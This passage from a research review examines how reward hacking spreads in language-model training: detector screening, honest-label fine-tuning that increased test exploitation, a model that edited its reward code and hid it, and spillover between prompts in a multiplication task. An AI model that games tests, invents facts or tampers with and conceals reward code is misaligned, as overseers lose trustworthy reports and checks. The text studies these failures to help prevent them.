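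The preliminary runs fit this reasoning. With a detector simulated at 90% accuracy, the penalty left an average exploit rate of 15%, and exploitation spread in one of three runs. Across all detectors, the exploit rate rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, out of equal numbers of each. In one of the failed screening runs, the detector removed more than half of the responses, so the few exploits it missed had a large influence on what was left of the batch.

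In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues compared these simulated detectors with two real ones, a probe trained to recognise deception from the model's activations and a larger language model that judged the responses. Most runs still ended in exploitation when either real detector determined the penalty. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well, even where the real detector had been equally or more accurate before training.

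The likely reason is that the simulated detectors made random errors, while a real detector makes systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit. Under the probe penalty, the model first adopted exploits that the probe already missed, and later its activations changed in ways that made the probe less accurate. Screening with the probe prevented the change in activations, but exploits that the probe missed from the start could still spread. With the language-model judge, screening worked no better than a penalty.

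Another of their experiments shows how much missed exploits can matter. The reward for writing short biographies gave too much weight to detail, so the model learned to invent facts. A probe that had caught 68% of exploits in advance caught only about 30% of those that emerged as exploitation spread. Even with the best probe settings Wong and colleagues found, exploitation was only 9 percentage points lower than with no intervention.

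Screening worked better in a medical chat task, where the model earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Wong and colleagues combined screening with easier questions and a more sensitive probe, which flagged more exploits but also more honest answers. Agreement with wrong diagnoses fell 22.4 points compared with no intervention, to about the level seen in runs without the flawed reward. Separate tests showed that each change contributed, so the improvement wasn't due to screening alone.

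### Honest answers that taught a model to exploit

Filtering can also fail when the data contain hardly any exploits and no reinforcement learning takes place. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by making an exception for the wrong test.

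Azarbal and colleagues generated the training data with an instruction to pass the tests even if this required such exceptions. The model exploited the tests in 28% of its responses. They then took up to ten responses per problem, used a language-model judge to identify the exploits, and kept only honest solutions. They also searched the data by hand and removed two or three exploits that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 examples.

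They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these examples with the original instruction still in the prompt, and another on the same responses without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy exploited the tests less than the original model did. The second exploited them significantly more than the original, even though its training examples all ended in honest programs.

Azarbal and colleagues think that the second copy learned from the reasoning written before each program. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. The instruction had been removed, so the copy learned to reason about passing the tests without being told to.

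A made-up example shows how this could outweigh the effect of the honest endings. Suppose the instruction makes the model reason about passing the tests in 60% of responses, and 40% of those end in an exploit. After the exploits are filtered out, 47% of the remaining responses still contain such reasoning. Without the instruction, the original model might reason this way only 5% of the time, and so exploit 2% of the time. If training raises the 5% to 47% and the model still exploits after 40% of such reasoning, the exploit rate rises to 19%. But training on honest endings should make exploits less likely after this reasoning, so the net effect depends on which change is larger.

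The results for other models fit this account. Training on the same examples without the instruction increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often exploited the tests before training. These two models may already have reasoned about the tests so much that the honest endings had the greater effect. Every model exploited the tests more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

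Azarbal and colleagues used these models to test another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text doesn't express it. Subliminal learning usually requires both models to share a base model, so it probably can't explain the whole effect. It may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. Azarbal later wrote that both suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning of the instruction were probably involved.

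The study lacks an important control, training on the programs alone without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is necessary. Azarbal agreed in the discussion of the results that this would be valuable. Training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much exploitation as training on examples that all contained exploits but kept the instruction. This comparison is less informative than it seems because, as a reader objected, a model trained with the instruction may learn to exploit only when told to.

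The experiment used supervised training, so the model learned to imitate stored responses and received no rewards or advantages. Those responses were generated with a different prompt from the one used in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model generates its responses with the training prompt, so this source of exploit-related reasoning is absent. Exploitation fell when the prompt stayed the same, which suggests that filtering alone wasn't the problem. Azarbal and colleagues say that swapping prompts is almost certainly not why leading models exploit rewards today.

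*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, later work from the same group, found that the contrast between the two prompts can also reduce exploitation, but only when the prompt used for generating responses discourages bad behaviour more than the prompt used for the update. The opposite contrast strongly encouraged exploitation.

### An exploit in an environment with no training

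An exploit also stays out of training if the model never trains in an environment where the exploit is possible. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then placed the model in a new environment where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

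The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven it also tried to hide what it had done. A control model trained to be helpful, but not on these tasks, never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137 edits, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

The model had never been rewarded for editing the reward code, so that reward couldn't have caused this increase. Rewards for the simpler exploits probably made the model more likely to edit the code in the new environment. But the control model had not received an equal amount of further training on honest tasks, so the comparison can't completely rule out drift. The behaviour was also very rare, occurring in 0.14% of trials.

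Later studies suggest such exploits may not require this training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller OpenAI models, none of them trained on the series, could exploit flawed tasks when they repeatedly reflected on their attempts within the prompt. The control model's count of zero therefore shows only that it didn't find the exploit under those test conditions, not that it was unable to.

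How far exploitation spreads from one task to another also varies. In *Supervised Finetuning on Low Harm Reward Hacking Generalises*, training models to exploit tasks where exploitation did minor harm raised their rate of successful exploitation from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. The tasks were synthetic and similarly structured, which probably made transfer easier.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models fine-tuned on some of these exploits used the others significantly more only when explicitly asked to exploit the problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily. Qwen 3 models were also slow to learn to exploit during reinforcement learning unless asked to look for exploits. Exploitation may have spread faster in the Qwen3-4B experiments because their single loophole worked on every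 problem, so the model didn't need to generalise from one exploit to another.

### Missed exploits, spillover or changed reasoning

When a detector is imperfect, the simplest explanation for an exploit's spread is that the detector misses some exploiting samples. These stay in training and earn reward, so the reward reinforces the exploit directly. The biography experiment fits this explanation well, because the probe missed most of the exploits that emerged. A few missed examples can also matter in supervised data, as they did for Khalifa and colleagues, whose fine-tuning data contained about 1% exploits.

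Two missed exploits among Azarbal and colleagues' 146 examples would be a similar proportion, but missed exploits are unlikely to explain their result. Khalifa and colleagues' models almost never exploited the test after fine-tuning alone, and Azarbal and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where they didn't need a judge to tell exploits from honest answers.

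They can't explain the four failures under perfect-label screening either, since the labels caught every response that met the definition. Changed reasoning is also a poor explanation for them, because Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning mode off. The best candidate is the rewards for correct programs that replaced the test. An experiment could check this by screening out every program that replaced the test, whether or not it was correct. If exploitation then stopped, the rewards for the correct ones had probably sustained it. If it continued at the same rate, the cause would have to be a less obvious form of spillover, or drift.

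## How do updates on other prompts and the size of the step change an exploit's probability?

Training on other prompts can make an exploit more or less common, depending largely on whether the checks on those prompts also accept it. Li and colleagues showed this in a model small enough to calculate exactly, and the effect disappeared when they gave each prompt its own copy of the model. They also found that a larger learning rate can make exploitation rise instead of fall, even with the same reward and number of steps. Their model only multiplies small numbers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to large language models.

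### Sixty-four prompts and a hundred answers

The prompts are the 64 multiplication problems whose factors are both from 2 to 9. An answer is any two-digit string from 00 to 99. The policy is a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 101,706 parameters. Because there are only 100 possible answers, Li and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of each one on every prompt throughout training, so most of their experiments used exact gradients, with no sampling noise.

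On each prompt, the check gives a reward of 1 to the correct answer and to one planted wrong answer. For 6 × 7, it might accept 83 as well as 42. No planted answer is correct for any of the 64 problems. The researchers varied how many prompts share the same planted answer, from a different one on each prompt to 83 on all 64. At both extremes, the check accepts one of the 99 wrong answers on each prompt, so counting the check's errors would not distinguish the two cases.

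Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on target answers, 3% of which were planted. This base model gave the correct answer 44.1% of the time, though it solved some problems far more often than others. Its hack fraction was 0.128, so on an average prompt about one in eight rewarded answers was wrong. If exploits were purely inherited from the base model, the hack fraction would stay at 0.128 during reinforcement learning.

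### How an update reaches another prompt

Suppose training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps. The log-probability of answer $y$ on prompt $x$ then changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient and the gradient of the average reward. The reward gradient is an average over all $N$ prompts, so the rate splits into one term per prompt:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac1N\sum_{x'}\mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\Big[r(x',y'),\;K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\Big]$$

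$$K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The kernel $K$ measures how much a change that makes $y'$ more probable on prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more probable on prompt $x$. The covariance is positive when the answers that earn more reward on $x'$ tend to be the ones that, when made more probable, also raise the probability of $y$ on $x$. The term with $x'=x$ is the effect of training on $x$ itself, and the other terms are spillover from other prompts. If every prompt has its own parameters, $K$ is zero between different prompts and the spillover terms vanish.

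Li and colleagues took this decomposition from earlier work. Tomihari (2026) derived a version for finite steps in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. Its error grows with the square of the learning rate, so it is accurate for small steps but less so for large ones.

Tomihari also measured the average cosine similarity between a language model's internal features on different prompts and responses. It was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. When features point in similar directions, one part of the kernel raises a rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the context. This suggests that spillover between prompts is common in real language models, although Tomihari did not study exploits.

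How much training on other prompts changes an exploit's probability also depends on which answers have similar gradients. *TraPO* (2025), a paper on semi-supervised training, derives how a GRPO update on one question changes a response to another. It argues that correct and incorrect responses have nearly orthogonal gradients, in which case rewarding correct answers on one question would hardly affect wrong answers on another. But the same wrong answer can have similar gradients on different questions. When all prompts shared a planted answer, Li and colleagues found that its gradients on different prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the correct answers. Although 0.29 is modest, the combined influence of 63 other prompts can easily exceed that of training on the prompt itself.

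### One prompt accepts the answer and another rejects it

Suppose the check accepts 83 for 6 × 7 but rejects it for 8 × 9, and the model writes 83 on 10% of its attempts at either problem. Suppose also that raising 83 on one prompt raises it just as much on the other, so the kernel is 1 in every case. Each prompt's push on 83 is then the answer's probability there multiplied by its advantage. The advantage is 1 minus the pass rate where 83 earns the reward, and 0 minus the pass rate where it doesn't. Averaging over the two prompts gives these rates of change in the log-probability of 83:

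| Pass rate on both prompts | Push from 6 × 7, which accepts 83 | Push from 8 × 9, which rejects 83 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.035 | −0.015 | +0.020 |
| 50% | +0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.005 | −0.045 | −0.040 |

The total push applies to both prompts, so at a pass rate of 30%, 83 becomes more common even on 8 × 9, where it earns nothing. It becomes rarer at 90%, even on 6 × 7, where it earns the full reward. If 83 earned the full reward on both prompts, both pushes would be positive until the pass rate reached 100%.

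With more prompts, the model may write the planted answer $h$ more often on some than on others, and the kernel may also differ. Li and colleagues therefore weight each prompt by both:

$$u_{\text{eff}}(x,h)=\frac{\sum_{x'\text{ accepts }h}w_{x'}}{\sum_{x'}w_{x'}},\qquad w_{x'}=K\big((x,h),(x',h)\big)\,\pi_\theta(h\mid x')$$

If the pass rate $\bar V$ is the same on all prompts, the combined effect of $h$'s own repetitions is to raise its probability when $u_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds $\bar V$. This condition does not include the check's overall rate of accepting wrong answers. Since the pass rate rises during training, the same exploit can become more probable at first and less probable later. The correct answer also becomes more probable through its own reward, so the hack fraction can fall even while $h$ is becoming more common.

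This formula covers only the effect of repeating the same answer on different prompts. The remaining spillover, such as the effect of learning to multiply correctly, was about as large. Compared with the exact spillover between prompts, the formula predicted the right sign at 93% of 28 averaged points but on only 70% of 672 individual prompts. It is therefore a rough guide to the direction of the effect, but too imprecise to locate exactly where suppression turns into amplification.

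### How exploitation changed as more prompts accepted the answer

Li and colleagues found that when every prompt had a different planted answer, training lowered the hack fraction from 0.128 to 0.025, averaged over ten random seeds, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same planted answer, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%. These results use the smallest learning rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best, which a developer could choose without knowing the correct answers.

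The increase from 0.128 to 0.160 is uncertain because it depends on one of the ten seeds, which ended at 0.56. The other nine ended between 0.02 and 0.22 and averaged about 0.11, slightly below the base model. There is better evidence that the final hack fraction increases with sharing. It rose by about 0.018 with each doubling of the number of prompts that shared an answer, and a similar trend appeared when the researchers assigned prompts to groups at random.

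Varying the number of wrong answers the check accepted per prompt, from one to eight, explained 12% of the variation in how the planted answers' log-odds against the correct answers changed. Varying the share of prompts that accepted each answer by the same factor explained 43%. In this task, whether the check made the same errors on different prompts predicted exploitation better than the number of errors did.

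### A separate copy of the model for each prompt

To test whether shared parameters caused the trend, Li and colleagues trained 64 copies of the same base transformer, each on a single prompt, for the same number of steps as the shared model. With separate copies, each doubling of the number of prompts that accepted the same answer changed the hack fraction by only 0.0019 (95% interval −0.0008 to 0.0050), compared with 0.0210 in the shared model under matched conditions. This is strong evidence that spillover between prompts produced nearly all of the trend in this model.

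However, the copies also show that most of the fall from 0.128 to 0.025 came from training within each prompt, not from spillover. The copies' hack fraction fell by 0.090 even when the check accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt. Because their hack fraction hardly depended on whether prompts shared a planted answer, it must have fallen by a similar amount when every prompt had a different one. The single-prompt gradient result predicts such a fall whenever the correct answer starts out more probable, although it doesn't strictly apply to these runs, which used Adam.

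When the prompts had different planted answers, few still favoured the planted answer at the end of training, so the hack fraction could fall little further and the log-odds are a better measure of suppression. The shared model lowered the planted answer's average log-odds against the correct answer by 1.00 more than the copies did, leaving the odds about 63% lower. When all prompts accepted the same answer, sharing raised the log-odds by 2.11, multiplying the odds by about eight. The intervals were wide (−1.56 to −0.36 and 0.75 to 3.85), but neither included zero.

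### Where the base model makes the mistake

In the main experiment, the base model had learned to give each planted answer more often on prompts that accept it than on prompts that reject it. When every prompt had a different planted answer, the model gave each answer with a probability of about 3.3% on its own prompt and 0.5% on each of the other 63. Those 63 prompts all rejected the answer, but together they accounted for about 91% of its probability summed over all prompts. When 16 prompts shared an answer, they were a quarter of the prompts but accounted for 68% of this sum, so updates on the rejecting prompts affected the answer's probability less than the number of those prompts suggests.

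Li and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of base model that wrote the same wrong answer at similar rates on all prompts. They started every run from this model and changed only which prompts accepted the answer. The model with parameters shared across prompts suppressed the answer more strongly than a control with separate parameters for each prompt, even when half the prompts accepted it. The difference in hack fraction was 0.069 (interval 0.060 to 0.079). When all prompts accepted the answer and the learning rate was tripled, the hack fraction rose by 0.439.

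So an exploit that earns reward on half the prompts can still become rarer if the model tries it equally often on the prompts where it fails. A model that had learned to use the exploit only where it works would receive much less negative feedback from those prompts.

### A larger step can reverse the result

The learning rate changed the outcome at least as much as sharing parameters across prompts did. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Adam at five learning rates, training for 400 steps each time. They also trained a lookup table that had separate parameters for each prompt and started from the same answer probabilities as the transformer. The results table shows the average change in hack fraction from the base model.

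| Learning rate | Shared model, different answers | Shared model, one answer for all | Lookup table, different answers | Lookup table, one answer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | +0.110 | +0.116 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 | +0.161 | +0.164 |

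When every prompt had a different planted answer, the planted answers became less probable under the shared model in all ten seeds at the three smallest learning rates, and more probable in all ten at the two largest. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy was only 27.5%. Rejection on other prompts therefore doesn't reliably protect against an exploit that works on one prompt.

The lookup table's hack fraction also rose with the learning rate, and by almost the same amount however many prompts shared an answer. The lookup table has no spillover between prompts, so Li and colleagues conclude that this part of the effect arises within each prompt. The ordinary tendency of gradient training to favour the more probable answer doesn't explain it, because the lookup table's hack fraction fell under plain gradient ascent at every learning rate tested. Adam's rescaling of the steps probably accounts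 for the difference, but Li and colleagues don't explain in detail why larger Adam steps favour the planted answers.

The evidence that the reversal is local to each prompt is less complete for the transformer. The separate copies were trained only at the three smallest learning rates, not at the two where the sign changed. Under plain gradient ascent, the shared transformer also went from suppression (−0.077) to amplification (+0.153) when the learning rate rose from 0.3 to 1, while the lookup table did not. Large steps may have made the shared transformer unstable, since it failed to learn the task at a learning rate of 3. Training the copies at the larger rates would help distinguish instability from spillover.

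When all prompts accepted the same answer, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 increased the average drift from +0.028 to +0.600. Sharing had a large effect at the higher rate, because the lookup table's hack fraction rose by only 0.021 there. The pass rate was almost exactly 100% at learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, but the final hack fractions were roughly 0.16, 0.73 and 1.00. A developer who saw only the reward could not have told that the policy trained at 0.001 mostly answered correctly and the one trained at 0.01 almost never did.

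This comparison gives clearer evidence about step size than the *SimHack* runs of Deng and colleagues, where a lower learning rate may only have delayed both learning and exploitation. In the multiplication task, the models learned to pass equally often, but larger steps led to more exploits. Because the planted answer always earned full reward, the increase in exploits isn't evidence of drift that would occur under any reward. The runs also weren't matched on KL divergence, so they don't show whether the larger steps increased exploitation by moving the policy further or by moving it in a different direction.

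Sampling and normalisation can have a similarly large effect. At a learning rate of 0.001, GRPO with groups of eight raised the hack fraction by 0.623 when all prompts accepted the same answer, compared with 0.028 for exact gradients. GRPO still suppressed planted answers that differed between prompts at all three learning rates tested. With plain gradient ascent at its smallest learning rate, the hack fraction ranged from 0.051 when the answers differed to 1.000 when all prompts shared one, and accuracy fell to zero in the shared case. Sharing an answer therefore affected the hack fraction under every training method, but the point at which suppression became amplification varied between methods.

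### Repairing shared errors

Whether a check's errors are shared across prompts also affects which to repair first. Li and colleagues trained a base model on two planted answers per prompt, one common to all prompts and one unique to each. They then compared making the check reject the common answer with making it reject all the unique answers. Each repair removed 64 errors, one per prompt.

At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At 0.003, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

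The lookup table also did 6 points better with the first repair, because the base model wrote the common answer more often. Subtracting those 6 points leaves an estimated benefit from sharing of 2 points at the lower learning rate, with an interval that includes zero, and 32 points at the higher rate. The advantage of repairing a shared error can be large, but it depends on the training settings.

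### What the KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty pulls the hack fraction back towards the base model's value, whichever way training had moved it. Li and colleagues planted a different answer on each prompt and found that training lowered the hack fraction by 0.104 without the penalty (β = 0) but left it unchanged at β = 0.3. The penalty prevented training from removing exploits, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because accuracy can't exceed about 87% if the hack fraction stays at 0.128, even when every answer passes.

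Moya and colleagues calculated how much protection a penalty guarantees if training starts at the base model and follows the exact gradient. If $p_0$ is the initial pass rate and $p_H$ the exploit's probability, both averaged over prompts, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\frac{1-p_0}{\beta},\qquad |p_H-p_{H,\text{base}}|\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

The guarantee is weak for ordinary values of β. The multiplication model started with a pass rate of 47.5%. With β at 0.3, the first inequality limits the divergence to 1.75, and the second then allows the exploit's probability to change by up to 94 percentage points. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points would require a β of about 26, which would prevent almost all learning. The penalty in the experiment kept the policy much closer to the base model's mix of accepted answers than this bound requires.

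### An apparent rise from pooling prompts

The pooled share of exploits can rise even under pure inheritance, when hard prompts have higher hack fractions. Let $a_x$ be the base model's pass rate on prompt $x$ and $\rho_x$ its hack fraction there. Li and colleagues show that, as the pass rate on every prompt rises to 100%, the pooled share changes by

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_x(a_x,\rho_x)}{\mathbb E_x[a_x]}$$

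In the multiplication task, this false rise of 0.057 would be twice the average increase of 0.028 that Li and colleagues measured at a learning rate of 0.001 when all prompts accepted the same answer. A study that used only the pooled share could therefore report moderate amplification where there was none, or miss a real decline if pooling offset it.

### Rejected responses can also favour an exploit

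Rejected responses can change whether exploits spread, even if the exploits and their rewards stay the same. Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight prompts. Each prompt had 16 correct responses, 16 exploits and 16 rejected responses, and a policy with four shared parameters chose among them. Each response had four numerical features, and the parameters determined how much each feature raised the response's probability. Correct responses averaged −1 on the second feature and exploits averaged +1, but on average they were otherwise alike.

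At the start, the check accepted two thirds of the policy's responses, and 30% of the accepted responses were exploits. The researchers varied only the rejected responses' average on the second feature. The table gives the initial values of the two terms in their growth condition. The first term reflects spillover from favouring correct responses over rejected ones, and the second reflects the exploits' own reward. If the sum is positive, exploits become more probable relative to correct responses.

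| Average of rejected responses | Spillover term | Exploits' own term | Sum | Probability of a correct response during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| +0.5 | −3.0 | +1.2 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

Moving away from rejected responses favoured the high values on the second feature typical of exploits when the rejected responses had low values, as correct ones did. Exploits became less likely too when the rejected responses had positive values. Similarly, a coding exploit might become rarer if it resembles programs that usually fail, and more common if most failing programs resemble honest attempts.

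The initial share of exploits among accepted responses also mattered. With the rejected average at −0.5, correct responses became more common throughout training when that share was 10% and less common throughout when it was 50%. This agrees with the growth condition, because the exploits' own term is proportional to their share.

Step size made little difference in this simulation. Moya and colleagues compared continuous training with plain gradient steps of various sizes, and the probabilities differed by only about 0.01 at the largest step. They did not use Adam here, and the policy was much simpler than a transformer, so this doesn't contradict the reversals in the multiplication task.

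### A test with a small language model

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The model had learned both to solve the task and to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began.

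Over 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty, the pass rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the rate of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. The hacked share, which Moya and colleagues pool across prompts, rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Pooling can't explain the fall in correct answers, because under inheritance the probability of a correct answer can't fall on any prompt.

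The test prompts were not in the training set, so the rise in exploits on them must have come from updates on other prompts, either through the rewards on those prompts or through drift. Because the copied digits differed from prompt to prompt, the model had learned a general method rather than one particular answer.

Another experiment provides evidence against drift as the main cause. After each GRPO step, the researchers added a correction that used correctness labels for the accepted responses to lower the estimated probability of exploits. With the same starting model and number of sampled responses, the correction reduced exploits from 39.1% to 1.7% of test responses and raised correct answers to 97.2%. When the researchers labelled only a quarter of accepted responses, correct answers still reached 95.2%. The correction added more updates but made exploits less frequent, so the amount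 of training alone did not determine the outcome.

The experiment doesn't isolate the spillover that Li and colleagues describe. At the start, copying the hint was more common than solving the task, so training on each prompt by itself could also have favoured copying. A comparison with hints that work on only some prompts would test the spillover more directly.

*SimHack* provides less direct evidence from larger models. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to identify prompts that contributed disproportionately to exploitation. In later training runs, acting on the simulator's predictions delayed exploitation. This is consistent with updates on some prompts making exploitation more likely on others, but a prompt could also contribute more because the model exploits it more often.

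### Could shared errors explain the conflicting studies?

Li and colleagues suggest that studies disagree about exploitation partly because their exploits work on different numbers of prompts. Each of Zhang's false positives works on one problem, while the exploit in *Countdown-Code* works on every puzzle. The suggestion is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways too. Moreover, Zhang's share of false positives stayed flat, which looks more like inheritance than the suppression seen in the multiplication model when each error worked on one prompt.

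Several features of the multiplication experiments limit how far their results apply to language models. The researchers planted the wrong answers through supervised training, so the policy did not have to discover them. An answer had only two digits, and a shared error was always the same two digits, whereas a language model can make the same mistake in many ways. The policy was also tiny, and every update used all the prompts. The results appeared in a workshop paper.

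Li and colleagues did not test their explanation on a large language model. They propose calculating $u_{\text{eff}}$ from the gradients of a real model and checking whether it predicts which wrong responses training amplifies. A natural place to start would be the programs from the MBPP experiment, which Zhang has released.
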